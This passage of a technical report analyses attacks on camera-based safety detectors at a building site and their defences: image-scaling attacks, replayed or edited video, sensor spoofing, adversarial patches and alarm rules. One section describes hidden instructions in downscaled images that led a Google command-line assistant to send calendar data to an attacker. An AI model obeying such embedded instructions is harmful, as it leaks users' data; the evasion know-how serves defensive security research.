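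Area scaling removes most of this opening by making each new pixel the mean of all the original pixels it replaces, about 39 on the drone. Suppose the worker's jacket has a brightness of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the ground 180. To make a new pixel in the jacket match the ground, the attacker would have to turn about 24 of the 39 original pixels white, which anyone looking at the full picture would notice.

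The experiments by Quiring and colleagues fit this estimate. Their attacks on area scaling made the classifier choose the attacker's class every time, but overwrote so much of the original picture that the image they were meant to hide was always visible. Averaging therefore makes the attack visible without preventing it. Visibility may not matter if a siren sounds automatically and nobody watches the video.

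Which method a system uses often depends on its software library. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed-width windows for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while Pillow widened them as the picture shrank. The 36 people in their user study always spotted attacks on bilinear or bicubic scaling in Pillow. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the manipulated images when the picture shrank by a factor of more than five, as the drone's picture does.

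*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that anti-aliasing, which smooths the picture before shrinking it, eliminated the attack and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. Quiring and colleagues also tested a filter that replaces the pixels the resizer will read with the median of their surroundings. It restored the correct class for at least 99.6% of the manipulated images. They caution that reading every pixel can take too long in real-time systems, so a small drone computer needs a speed test before switching methods.

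An attacker has to know the scaling method and the model's input size, but nothing else about the model. Xiao and colleagues worked out both for cloud image services by submitting up to 150 test images. They then sent 935 manipulated pictures, none of which originally showed a sheep or anything like one, and Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent's services labelled every one "sheep" or "goat". On the building site, an attacker could look up the input size of a published detector, and the common libraries offer only a handful of scaling methods.

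#### Newer targets and the limits of the attack

Since 2025, researchers have used image scaling to insert hidden text instructions into AI systems that read images. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in images that became readable only after the image was shrunk. The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In one demonstration, an uploaded picture caused Google's command-line assistant, which was set to allow such actions without confirmation, to send the user's calendar data to an attacker.

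*Chameleon* (2025) reports an 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash for images adjusted according to the model's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 58.75% across four commercial models when images were severely downscaled. The rate was 17.68% at a final size of 128 by 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336 by 336. Camera systems that send images to a vision-language model should therefore avoid very small inputs.

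Trail of Bits suggests, without having tested it, that edge devices may be more exposed than cloud systems because they more often enforce a fixed picture size and use poor scaling methods. Even a fixed camera, whose picture size never changes, often needs a resizer. Xiao and colleagues point to sample driving models from NVIDIA that accept 200 by 66 pixels, a size that none of the cameras recommended for them produces.

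All these demonstrations used image files, in which the attacker could set individual pixels. An attacker can't control a live scene this precisely. To reach the pixels that the drone's resizer reads, someone on the ground would have to lay out marks about 2 centimetres wide and 14 centimetres apart, aligned with a sampling grid that shifts whenever the drone drifts. The lens would blur the marks, and the image signal processor would mix each one with its neighbours as it filled in the missing colours. The attack therefore suits someone who uploads a file or intercepts the video. Quiring and Rieck showed in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) that it can also hide content in training pictures.

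### Replayed, substituted and mistimed video

The simplest attack for someone with access to the video link is to replay old footage. Replacing the live picture with a recording of an empty exclusion zone hides a worker from both the detector and the operator. The attacker needs a recording of the same view in similar light, and the crane, shadows and weather in it should match the live scene. This is easier on a night shift under floodlights than on a cloudy afternoon.

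Peri and Wool built a tool that inserted false pictures into their test car's camera stream. They assume an attacker who has taken over another component on the car's network and sits between the camera and the driver-assistance computer, on a connection without cryptographic protection. The tool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or only a patch showing a stop sign, and an off-the-shelf detector recognized the sign. Replacing a stripe altered less than 10% of the frame. The attacker did not need to know the detector's weights, because the detector is supposed to recognize stop signs.

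Other sensors in a car would not necessarily prevent this. Peri and Wool argue that many vehicles brake when even one sensor reports a hazard with high confidence. Similarly, one falsified camera feed at the building site can trigger a false alarm, but to hide a worker, the attacker has to falsify the feed from every camera that sees him.

Replaying an empty scene removes everyone from the video, which an operator might find odd. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that removed only chosen road users from footage of an intersection in South Carolina. The attacker has access to the roadside computer or to the video before it reaches the detector. The attacker's software finds each target with its own detector and covers it with the same area from an earlier, unoccupied frame.

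The attack reduced detections by up to 97.59% and succeeded in 94.48% of frames. Several ready-made tools for detecting image tampering had limited success telling the altered frames from real ones. The altered frames scored above 0.996 on a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, but most of each frame was untouched, so the score is a poor measure of the patches themselves.

The processing took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a graphics processor, or about 6 to 13 frames a second. That is too slow to alter every frame from a camera that delivers 30 a second, but many edge detectors skip frames. The method also requires a fixed camera, because the replacement has to come from the same position in an earlier frame. All twelve cameras on the site are fixed, but the drone drifts, so the attacker would have to correct for its movement first.

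An attacker can also change the timestamps on images without altering the pixels. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner. The system paired measurements taken within 0.10 seconds of each other. When the attacker repeatedly set the master clock back by 0.20 seconds, the system began to pair pictures and scans from different moments, which degraded its object detection. If a drone flying at 5 metres a second matched its pictures with positions recorded 0.2 seconds earlier, it would misplace every worker by a metre.

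Frame numbers and timestamps can reveal a careless replay, but only if the receiver checks them. The protocol in the test car does not require this check. Peri and Wool found that the camera maker's default software skipped it, while another program raised an error when old frames arrived. They also tried checking the colours and movement in the picture. These checks caught naive attackers, but slightly more sophisticated ones evaded them easily. Investigators can also examine stored footage. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) cites methods for finding duplicated, inserted and deleted frames, but finding them after the shift would be too late to protect the worker.

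### Falsifying a drone's images and motion data together

A drone that steers by its camera gives the defender another way to detect tampering. If a false picture makes the drone move, its satellite positioning and motion sensors register the movement, and their readings no longer match the picture. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, examined whether an attacker could avoid this mismatch by falsifying both the pictures and the sensor readings.

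In the simulation, a drone either followed a vehicle carrying a square marker or landed on it. The attacker can read and replace the current images and sensor readings, knows how the drone responds to its motors, and has a background picture to paste the vehicle into. The attack starts with a tiny error and lets it grow as the drone's physics would allow. At each moment, the attacker sends the image and sensor readings that the drone would receive if it were still on course.

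Khazraei and colleagues call such an attack ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector and at every moment,

p_TD − p_FA ≤ ε,

where p_TD is the probability that the detector raises an alarm during the attack and p_FA the probability that it does so without one. With ε close to zero, the alarm tells the defender almost nothing. The simulations could only test two detectors, one that compares the readings with a physical model of the drone and one that learned normal behaviour from data. Both had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

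Alarm rates stayed at about 1% during the attack, while the drone moved up to 3 metres off course in the tracking mission and 1 metre in the landing mission. A larger initial error raised detection rates to between 26% and 79%, so the attacker had to choose between a faster attack and a lower chance of detection.

When the attacker falsified only the images, the detectors did much better. In one mission, they caught 0.4-metre deviations at rates of 79% and 42%, and caught every deviation of 0.6 metres or more. In the other, the rates at 0.4 metres were 65% and 64%. The detectors often missed smaller deviations, with rates of only 1% and 5% at 0.2 metres in the first mission.

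In simulation, an attacker who alters only the images would therefore probably be noticed once the drone had moved about half a metre. Outside simulation, wind and vibration would make the alarm threshold harder to set, but the attacker would also have to produce convincing images of a real scene instead of moving one marker across a known background.

The check works because the false picture changes the drone's flight. The drone on the building site hovers and watches a zone, so erasing a worker from its picture would not move it, and the check would miss the tampering. The motion sensors could still help detect a replay, since the small sways in old footage would not match the gyroscope's current readings.

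### Why control of the stream makes small perturbations unnecessary

Much of the research on adversarial attacks studies image changes that are too faint for people to notice but make a model err. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) applies this approach to live video. The attacker intercepts the stream or has installed malware ahead of the classifier, and knows the model and its training data. They aim to make the system misclassify chosen actions but still recognize all others.

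An attacker with that access has easier options. Replaying old footage requires no knowledge of the model, and the object removal by Hasan and colleagues requires only the attacker's own detector. Both keep working when the defender retrains the model or makes it robust to small changes. A faint perturbation leaves the worker visible to an operator watching the screen, whereas a substituted picture hides the worker from the operator too. Quiring and colleagues similarly observe that scaling attacks would be trivial if the attacker did not have to hide the change from people, because the attacker could then overwrite the picture.

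A threat model is inconsistent if it gives the attacker control of the video stream but tests only small pixel changes. Gaining control is the hardest part of the attack, and the test omits the strongest attacks that control makes possible. A system that passes may still fail when an attacker replays a ten-second recording. GuardAI lists digital manipulation of pixel values among its attack surfaces, so by this reasoning its test flights should include replayed and substituted frames.

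An attacker with full access may still prefer a perturbation because the worker stays visible in the recording, so an investigator may blame an ordinary detector error and never look for an intruder. A small implant on the cable might also have enough computing power to add a precomputed pattern but not to edit video in real time, although replaying earlier footage takes little computing power too. Some attackers can only add to the picture, not replace it, as with most radio interference. Anyone whose threat model relies on one of these limits should state it. Tests with small perturbations are still useful for measuring how fragile a model is, but they do not measure the security of the video link.

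The same argument applies to the computer that runs the model. In Hasan and colleagues' scenario, the roadside computer detects no pedestrian, and vehicles receive a message that the intersection is clear. An attacker who fully controlled that computer could send the message without editing the video. Editing the video makes sense mainly for an attacker who can reach the stream but not the alarm software, or who also needs to deceive the people watching it.

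### Encrypted links and signed video

Authenticated encryption protects a video link against both faint perturbations and wholesale replacement, because the receiver rejects any frame in which even one bit has changed in transit. It also prevents an eavesdropper from collecting footage to replay later. The protection ends where the receiver decrypts the video, so it does not stop an intruder inside the camera or the computer.

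Encryption can also be hard to use on a drone's radio link. In *SoK: The Cyber Attack Surface of Unmanned Vehicles (UxVs)* (2026), a review of 1,899 studies, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh explain that low bandwidth, unstable coverage and noise make standard security mechanisms difficult to apply and force trade-offs between security, delay and mission safety.

Signing the video protects frames even after they leave the link. The camera computes a short digest of each frame or group of frames and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the content is unchanged. The signature must also cover the frame number and time, or an attacker could replay old frames. Resizing or recompressing the video breaks the signature, so the computer must check it before preparing the frames for the model. A thief who extracts the key from a camera can sign anything, and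 an intruder who controls the computer can turn off the check. To guard against altered software, the device needs signed firmware and a way to prove what software it is running.

For equipment without cryptography, Peri and Wool propose a random challenge. The receiver sends the camera requests to change the width of each frame by a few pixels, then checks that the frames have the requested width. Against this defence, their best attack had a 0.2% chance of showing a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds. But they assume that the attacker cannot read the requests to the camera or alter a frame in transit. An attacker who could do both could fit the false picture to the requested width.

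A signature proves only that a particular camera produced a particular frame. If a radio wave has put a coloured strip across the picture, or a lamp has brightened some of its rows, the camera still signs the frame. Signing the frame closer to the sensor helps against a compromised image signal processor, but no signature can correct what the sensor recorded. A printed pattern on a worker's jacket would also reach the detector with a valid signature.

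## Patches and other objects placed in the scene

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a model err when it appears in the picture. It can be a sheet on a car roof, a print on a jacket or an image on a screen. An attacker who uses one needs access to the scene but not to the camera, the video link or the computer. To compute the patch, the attacker usually needs a copy of the target model or a similar one, but can do that work long before coming near the site.

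### Computing a patch

An attacker computes a patch by adjusting its pattern while holding the detector's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. The pattern starts as random noise. A program scales it to a fixed fraction of each target's bounding box, pastes it onto the targets in a collection of pictures and runs the detector. The program then calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the detector's confidence, changes the pixels to lower it, and repeats the process many times.

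A pattern fitted to a single picture would probably stop working when the target turned or a cloud covered the sun. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation (EOT), which, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) explains, makes adversarial patterns robust to changing physical conditions. The program varies the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random and minimizes the average confidence. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

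P* = argmin_P ( E_{x,t}[ C(f_θ(A(x, t(P)))) ] + λR(P) ).

- P is the pattern, and P* is the one that makes the expression in brackets smallest.
- x is a picture from the attacker's collection.
- t is a random transformation that imitates a change in distance, angle or light.
- A pastes the transformed pattern t(P) onto the target in x.
- f_θ is the detector, with its weights θ held fixed.
- C is the confidence that the detector gives to the target.
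- E is the average over all pictures and transformations.
- R(P) is a penalty for patterns that would not survive printing or blurring, and λ sets how much it counts.

When computing their patch, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur. They also penalize vivid colours, to make the patch less conspicuous to people. They shift the patch's colours at random instead of matching one printer, because printers and inks reproduce colours differently.

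A patch optimized to minimize the detector's average confidence can still fail in some conditions. If the detector's confidence in a worker is 0.1 in nine poses and 0.8 in the tenth, the average is only 0.17, but the detector will still find him in the tenth pose. A patch that hides someone in most test pictures may therefore not hide him all the way across the exclusion zone.

A pixel-level perturbation works under different limits. The attacker looks for a change δ to the whole picture that maximizes

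L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

L measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer y, and ε keeps the change to each pixel too small for people to notice. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust give an example in which such a change stops a model on an edge computer from marking a ship in a satellite picture. The attacker must add δ to the digital picture, so on the building site they would need access to the video stream, which would also let them carry out a simple replay. A patch attacker places a pattern in the scene instead of altering the digital picture. The pattern can look as strange as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small part of the scene, and its image has to pass through the lens, the image signal processor and the resizer.

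### How many pixels a printed pattern gets

The resizer makes the building-site drone much harder to fool. The table compares the drone's view from 50 metres with other ways of watching the same worker, assuming the same lens and picture size.

| Camera | Width of the scene | One input pixel covers | Shoulders, 50 cm | Printed pattern, 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m | 90 m | 14 cm | 3.6 pixels | 2.1 pixels |
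| Drone at 50 m with 4× zoom | 22.5 m | 3.5 cm | 14 pixels | 8.5 pixels |
| Drone at 12.5 m | 22.5 m | 3.5 cm | 14 pixels | 8.5 pixels |
| Drone at 50 m, picture cut into tiles | 90 m | 2.25 cm | 22 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Fixed camera 8 m from the worker | 14.4 m | 2.25 cm | 22 pixels | 13 pixels |

A drone camera pointing straight down captures a worker's helmet and shoulders, an area of roughly 50 by 30 centimetres. Shrestha and colleagues used patches covering 30% of the target's bounding box, which here would be a square 21 centimetres wide, or one and a half pixels in the model's input. A light stripe and a dark stripe side by side need at least two pixels in total, or 28 centimetres, to remain visible as stripes. The attacker can therefore control little more than the patch's overall colour, and a jacket the colour of the ground would work as well. The detector may also miss the worker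 without any attack, because the worker covers so few pixels.

Zooming in by a factor of four, or descending to 12.5 metres, gives the model enough pixels to recognize a worker but narrows the view to a quarter of its former width. Tiling keeps the full width, but the software would have to cut the picture into at least 49 tiles of 640 by 480 pixels and run the detector on each. Each picture would take about a second at the 44 images a second that Ye and Kyrkou measured for the smallest detector at 10 watts.

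All these measures also give the model a more detailed image of the attacker's pattern. The system still needs enough resolution to detect workers, but a robustness test done before such an upgrade no longer applies after it. On this site, the fixed cameras are the more likely target for a printed pattern. They also film people from the side, where clothing has more room for one. A 40 by 50 centimetre print on the back of a jacket would cover about 18 by 22 pixels at 8 metres.

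### Patches pasted into drone footage

Most experiments on drone footage use software to paste the pattern into existing pictures. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an early example by Den Hollander and colleagues, who computed a patch against a YOLOv2 detector trained on aerial images and reduced its performance by 47%.

Shrestha and colleagues attacked a small and a large version of YOLOv5 on VisDrone, a public collection of pictures taken by drones, with full knowledge of the models' weights and training data. Without patches, the small version reached an mAP of 66% over cars, trucks, buses and people. Patches of random noise lowered it to 40%, and computed patches lowered it to 11%. People were especially easy to hide, as their score fell from 68% to 53% with random noise and to 3% with the computed patch.

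The random-noise patch serves as a control. Any patch hides part of the object, so a drop in the score does not in itself show that the pattern has misled the model. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) attacked seven detectors sized for drones, again with full access to each model, using patches that covered 20% of each vehicle's box. Among vehicles that the detector had found before the attack, the average attack success rate was 84% for computed patches, 55% for random noise and 53% for plain grey. Random noise therefore produced much of the effect, and computing the pattern added about 30 percentage points over plain grey.

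Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same detector and dataset. When the patch covers 20% of the bounding box, Shrestha and colleagues report a success rate of 41% against the small YOLOv5, and Pathak and colleagues report 85%. The two teams trained their patches differently, and Shrestha and colleagues counted only cars, while Pathak and colleagues averaged over four vehicle classes and all levels of recall. Patch size also affects the rate, which rose to 78% in Shrestha and colleagues' tests when the patch covered 30% of the box.

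GuardAI published its first patch tests in January 2026. In *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe four patterns pasted onto objects in VisDrone pictures: random noise, plain grey, plain white and a checkerboard. None was designed to fool the YOLOv5 detector, so they are in effect control patches with no attack to compare them with.

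| Pattern | Size in pixels | Average precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | – |
| Random noise | 64 × 64 | 17.8% | 47.2% |
| Grey | 64 × 64 | 16.5% | 57.7% |
| White | 32 × 32 | 35.6% | 30.3% |
| Checkerboard | 32 × 32 | 34.3% | 43.4% |

Pikoulis and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need a sophisticated pattern, which would make the attack easier. But the patches they tested were large. On the building-site drone, 64 pixels correspond to 1.4 metres in the original picture and 9 metres in the model's input, so a square of that size would cover a worker completely. Only the larger patches were rotated and placed at random, so the results cannot be used to determine which pattern works best. The model scored 99.3% without a patch, far above the 64 to 71% that Shrestha and colleagues measured for YOLOv5 on VisDrone, which suggests that the selected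 scenes were unusually easy. GuardAI plans to test computed patches next.

An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to use a plain board, and the subcontractor could carry a sheet of plasterboard around a building site without anyone questioning it. It is uncertain how well this would work, because detectors trained on pictures from their own site resisted meaningless patches much better in another study. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) put patches of random noise on cars filmed by a drone above a car park. The average confidence of a detector retrained on such footage fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

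Both VisDrone studies with computed patches also excluded very small objects, to leave room for a patch on every target. Shrestha and colleagues removed objects that covered less than 0.05% of the picture, and Pathak and colleagues set the limit at 0.1%. In the picture from 50 metres, these limits equal about 3 and 6 square metres of ground. A car exceeds both, but a worker seen from above covers only about 0.15 square metres. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence that a patch could hide a worker from that drone. A worker standing 8 metres from a fixed camera would easily exceed both limits.

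### Printed patches on real vehicles

A digitally pasted patch is sharper and brighter than a printed one. Wang and colleagues point out that the digital patch is unaffected by its surroundings and appears to emit light, while paper reflects the light that falls on it.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early physical attack on a car detector, using patches on the car's roof. It also proposes an "off car" design that surrounds the vehicle without covering it. The paper calls physical attacks a realistic threat but reports that their success depended on lighting, weather, season and distance to the camera. The off-car design is also limited because it stays behind when the car drives away.

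Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same street scene, filmed by a stationary camera from above. They fixed printed patches to car roofs and measured the detector's average confidence in the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting an object. The attacker had computed the patch on a public model, a YOLOv3 detector trained on aerial pictures of cars. The printed patch reduced that model's confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. It reduced the confidence of a version retrained on 780 pictures of the street from 0.96 to 0.38. The pasted patch reduced the retrained version's confidence to 0.36, so printing weakened the patch very little in this scene. The paper does not give the camera's height or the patch's size in centimetres.

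The printed patch also worked on moving targets. For safety reasons, Wang and colleagues tested motion blur on three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors, and the patch reduced the retrained detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.23. Pathak and colleagues photographed 1:50 scale toy cars from 1 to 6 feet away, which corresponds to about 15 to 90 metres at full scale. They show a printed patch hiding a car but give no success rate, and a laboratory does not reproduce haze or a drone's vibration.

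*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a similar test, with patches computed against an aerial vehicle detector, then printed and placed in real surroundings. According to the paper, changes in the environment can make a patch significantly less effective in the real world than on the computer. A patch that hides cars from an aerial camera may not hide people, who appear much smaller. From the building-site drone at 50 metres, a car 4.5 metres long spans about 32 pixels of the model's input, nine times the width of a worker's shoulders.

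Patterns worn on clothing are also harder to design because cloth folds. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* cites adversarial T-shirts, whose designers computed a pattern that deforms with the fabric to attack a person detector. Accounting for folds means adding them to the transformations t in the formula above. A stiff surface avoids this problem, as with the umbrella in FlyTrap, an attack on drones that follow people.

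The aerial studies described here tested detectors of vehicles and people, so their results may not hold for detectors of helmets, fire, smoke or crowds. Someone who wants to enter a zone without a helmet has to make the detector report a helmet that isn't there, which is a different objective from lowering its confidence in a car. An attacker can't attach a patch to smoke, so they would have to place an object beside the smoke or between it and the camera. Hiding one person hardly changes a crowd count, so many people would have to wear the pattern.

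### Transfer between detectors

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether a patch for cars computed on one detector would also work on others. It succeeded 78.1% of the time on the small YOLOv5 used to compute it, 75.7% on the same architecture trained from a different starting point, and 69.0% and 79.0% on two versions of the large YOLOv5. They think the patch likely transferred well because the small and large versions share much of their design. They left tests on other detector families to future work.

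Wang and colleagues tested the patch computed on the public YOLOv3 model against YOLOv11n, a much newer and smaller detector suited to drones. The confidence of a retrained YOLOv11n fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold. In this test, using a different architecture therefore gave more protection than retraining the same one, although the test covered only one type of patch. An attacker could also compute a pattern on several detectors at once.

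The building site's supplier may have retrained a published model on site footage and regard the private weights as a safeguard. The street experiment gives little support for this. Retraining raised the confidence under attack from 0.14 to 0.36 with pasted patches, but most cars would still have gone unreported. However, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker an unusual advantage by letting them use the same street pictures as the defender. A subcontractor could approximate this by taking photographs, although perhaps not from mast height.

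### Defences, and whether the attacker knew about them

A defence that stops existing patches may fail against a patch computed to get past it. The attacker only has to include the defence in the formula used to compute the patch, so that the pattern must survive the defence and then lower the detector's confidence. The last column of the table shows whether the researchers tested against such a patch.

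| Defence | What it faced | Result | Attack adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring covered pixels (Pathak and colleagues) | Computed patches pasted onto vehicles | Attack success fell from 84% to 59% | No |
| Finding and painting over patches (Pikoulis and colleagues) | Patches pasted into ordinary photographs | 37% to 89% of attacked pictures recovered | No |
| ARMOR training (Wang and colleagues) | Patches pasted onto car roofs | Average confidence of 0.62, against 0.14 for ordinary retraining | Yes |
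| ARMOR training (Wang and colleagues) | Patches printed and fixed to car roofs | Average confidence of 0.75, against 0.38 | No |
| Purification (Pikoulis and colleagues) | Pixel-level perturbations of face photographs | Accuracy under attack of 74.3%, against 55.7% for an older purifier | Yes, with a doubt explained below |
| Infrared fallback (Pikoulis and colleagues) | A patch computed for both cameras | Colour, infrared and combined detection all suppressed | Attack targeted both cameras |

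#### Patch removal

Pathak and colleagues treat a patch as an obstruction and use a small neural network to reconstruct what lies behind it. They trained the network on vehicles covered with ordinary textures, so it needs neither examples of adversarial patches nor knowledge of the detector. It added only about 4% to the processing time. But with the defence in place, attacks still succeeded 59% of the time, more than the 53% that a plain grey square achieved without any defence. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that patterns unlike the training textures will probably escape the network, so an attacker who knows how it was trained could choose such patterns.

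SaliSAM, GuardAI's own method, needs no training. It looks for the regions that activate the detector most strongly, traces their outlines with a general segmentation model, and paints them over. It recovered 86% of pictures with a single patch in a set of photographs of people, and 56% in a more varied set. It also caused wrong predictions in 1% and 2% of the pictures without an attack in the two sets. All these photographs were taken at ground level. In an aerial picture, a region that stands out may well be a worker in an orange jacket, and SaliSAM could paint over the worker.

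Finding and masking a patch does not always restore detection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a patch-removal method called PAD raised the retrained detector's confidence from 0.36 to only 0.48. In one picture with two patches, PAD found and masked only one, and the detector still missed the car.

#### Adversarial training and ARMOR

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and a single site may have only a few hundred labelled pictures. When Wang and colleagues retrained an existing detector this way, the training was highly unstable and gave poor results in every setting.

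Their alternative, ARMOR, uses the boxes that people have already drawn for ordinary training:

1. The detector first learns from normal pictures of the site.
2. It then learns from pictures in which everything outside the boxes is black, with a patch of random noise on each car.
3. Finally, it learns from a mixture of blackened and normal pictures.

The black background makes the detector rely on the car itself, and the random patches train it to recognize a car even with a square on its roof. Neither requires the attacker's formula. With random patches alone, the detector's confidence under an adapted attack was 0.25. The blackened pictures raised it to 0.59, but the detector then reported cars throughout the background because it had learned to treat anything not black as an object. The final step removed most of these false detections.

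Wang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the adapted attack. Starting the computation from random noise instead of an existing patch reduced ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48. This is well above the other defences' 0.14 to 0.30 but just below the usual threshold, so an attacker who knows the weights and the training method has a fair chance of hiding a car. Three of the other defences, including PAD, had an easier test because the patch they faced was computed against the retrained detector rather than the defence itself. Their results would probably have been no better against a fully adapted attack.

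When nobody is attacking, ARMOR leaves the detector less confident than ordinary retraining does. Average confidence was 0.92 compared with 0.96 in sharp pictures, and 0.65 compared with 0.95 on moving model cars. Wang and colleagues tested only cars, so a site that adopts the method should check how well it detects people who are running. ARMOR may also work less well on very small targets, because a detector might need the surroundings to recognize a worker who takes up only a few pixels.

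#### Purification

A purifier cleans the picture before the detector receives it. GuardAI's version adds noise to the picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. Removing the noise should also remove the attacker's small changes. Savva and colleagues report that the project's compact purifier raised accuracy under a strong adaptive attack from 55.7% to 74.3%.

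These figures come from a test in which a classifier judged whether people in face photographs were smiling, so they do not concern patches or drones. The 55.7% is the score of a standard diffusion purifier, not of an unprotected model. On AID, a collection of aerial photographs, the larger version of GuardAI's purifier kept accuracy at 60 to 64% under three pixel-level attacks, two of which reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 87% to 71%, a loss an operator would face every day, even without an attack.

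The adaptive attack on the face classifier tried to calculate how changes to the picture would pass through the purifier. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the purifier's good score to gradient masking, which hides the information an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. This weakens the result, because an attack without a useful gradient may fail even when a harmful change exists. Wang and colleagues remove one source of such masking in their own attacks, and cite earlier warnings of a "false sense of security" from defences of this kind. A search for harmful changes that doesn't use gradients would be a better test of the purifier.

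Purification is also slow. On a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and drones, the compact purifier took 3.1 seconds for each high-resolution face photograph, compared with 214 seconds for a standard purifier. A worker walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than 4 metres in that time, which may be enough to enter the exclusion zone before the detector receives the image.

GuardAI is also developing LightPure, a faster filter for driving scenes that suppresses suspicious fine detail. Such a filter has little to remove from patches with smooth patterns. Against Wang and colleagues' patches, JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, raised the retrained detector's confidence only from 0.36 to 0.42.

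#### Infrared fallback

GuardAI's infrared fallback runs a separate detector on each camera's images. When boxes from the two detectors overlap by at least half, the system keeps only the infrared box; otherwise it keeps both. Savva and colleagues tested the fallback with random noise. Pikoulis and colleagues report different figures for such a test but a similar pattern, with an mAP of 20.3% for colour alone, 27.5% for infrared alone and 28.4% for both. Nearly all of the benefit came from the infrared camera. Adding the colour boxes raised recall from 91% to 93% but lowered precision from 66% to 52%.

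Pikoulis and colleagues also tried a computed patch designed to work on both cameras. Their program rated each candidate by the lower of its two success rates, so a pattern that fooled only the colour camera scored badly. The resulting patch suppressed detection in colour, in infrared and in the combined system, though less strongly in infrared. They give no figures for this attack and list further tests with physical patches as future work. A physical version would need materials that differ in temperature or in how they emit heat, as well as in colour.

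Because the rule for combining the boxes keeps a box from either detector, an attacker has to defeat both detectors to hide a worker but only has to fool one to cause a false alarm.

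## Attacks on tracking, alarm rules and scene descriptions

Most patch experiments count the images in which a detector misses its target. An alarm usually depends on several frames, so an attacker who hides a worker in most of them may still set it off. The steps after detection also give attackers new targets. An attacker can cause tracking errors or slow the device until the alarm comes too late. If a language model describes the scene, an attacker can also put text in front of the camera to influence the description.

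### Alarm rules over several frames

Suppose the building site's system sounds the siren when the detector finds a person in the exclusion zone in at least 3 of 10 consecutive frames. This rule keeps a single false detection from stopping the crane. If the detector normally finds a worker in 90% of frames, the system almost never misses him.

Now suppose an attack cuts detection to 20% of frames. If each frame succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that X, the number of detections in the window, reaches three is

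P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − (0.8^10 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 + 45 × 0.2^2 × 0.8^8) ≈ 0.32.

The terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two detections. If the device analyses ten frames a second, a worker who stays in the zone for six seconds passes through six separate windows. If an attack hides the worker in four frames out of five, the chance that at least one window raises the alarm is 1 − 0.68^6, or about 0.90. To keep that chance below 5%, the attacker would have to cut detection to less than 5% of frames.

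These figures change when frames fail together:

| How failures are related | Alarm in one window | Alarm in six windows |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Frames in a window fail together, windows independent | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| All sixty frames fail together | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A printed pattern tends towards the last row because it stays in view. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same pose, distance and light, so the detector gives them nearly the same score. Detection returns when something changes, for instance when the worker turns or walks into shadow, and then usually lasts for many frames. The chance of detection therefore depends more on how many different poses and lighting conditions he passes through than on the number of frames. Interference that varies from frame to frame, such as random sensor noise, is closer to the independent case.

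Converting a per-frame success rate into an alarm rate therefore requires knowing how the attack's failures cluster. The object removal by Hasan and colleagues succeeded in 94.48% of frames. If the detector found the person in the remaining 5.5% and those frames were scattered at random, a 3-of-10 rule would still raise the alarm within a minute about 60% of the time. If those frames all belonged to a few clips, the alarm would sound only in those clips. For safety monitoring, a more useful measure is the share of entries into the zone that raise no alarm.

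A second camera helps if its failures have a different cause. If two cameras each have an independent 0.20 chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is only 0.36. The gain is much larger if the pattern is out of the second camera's view. For example, if the pattern is printed only on the back of a jacket, a camera facing the worker would detect them at its usual rate. But a jacket printed on both sides could defeat both cameras if they run the same model. For the second camera to help, the siren must also sound when either camera reports a person, so the two cameras' false alarms add up.

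### FlyTrap: drawing a drone closer

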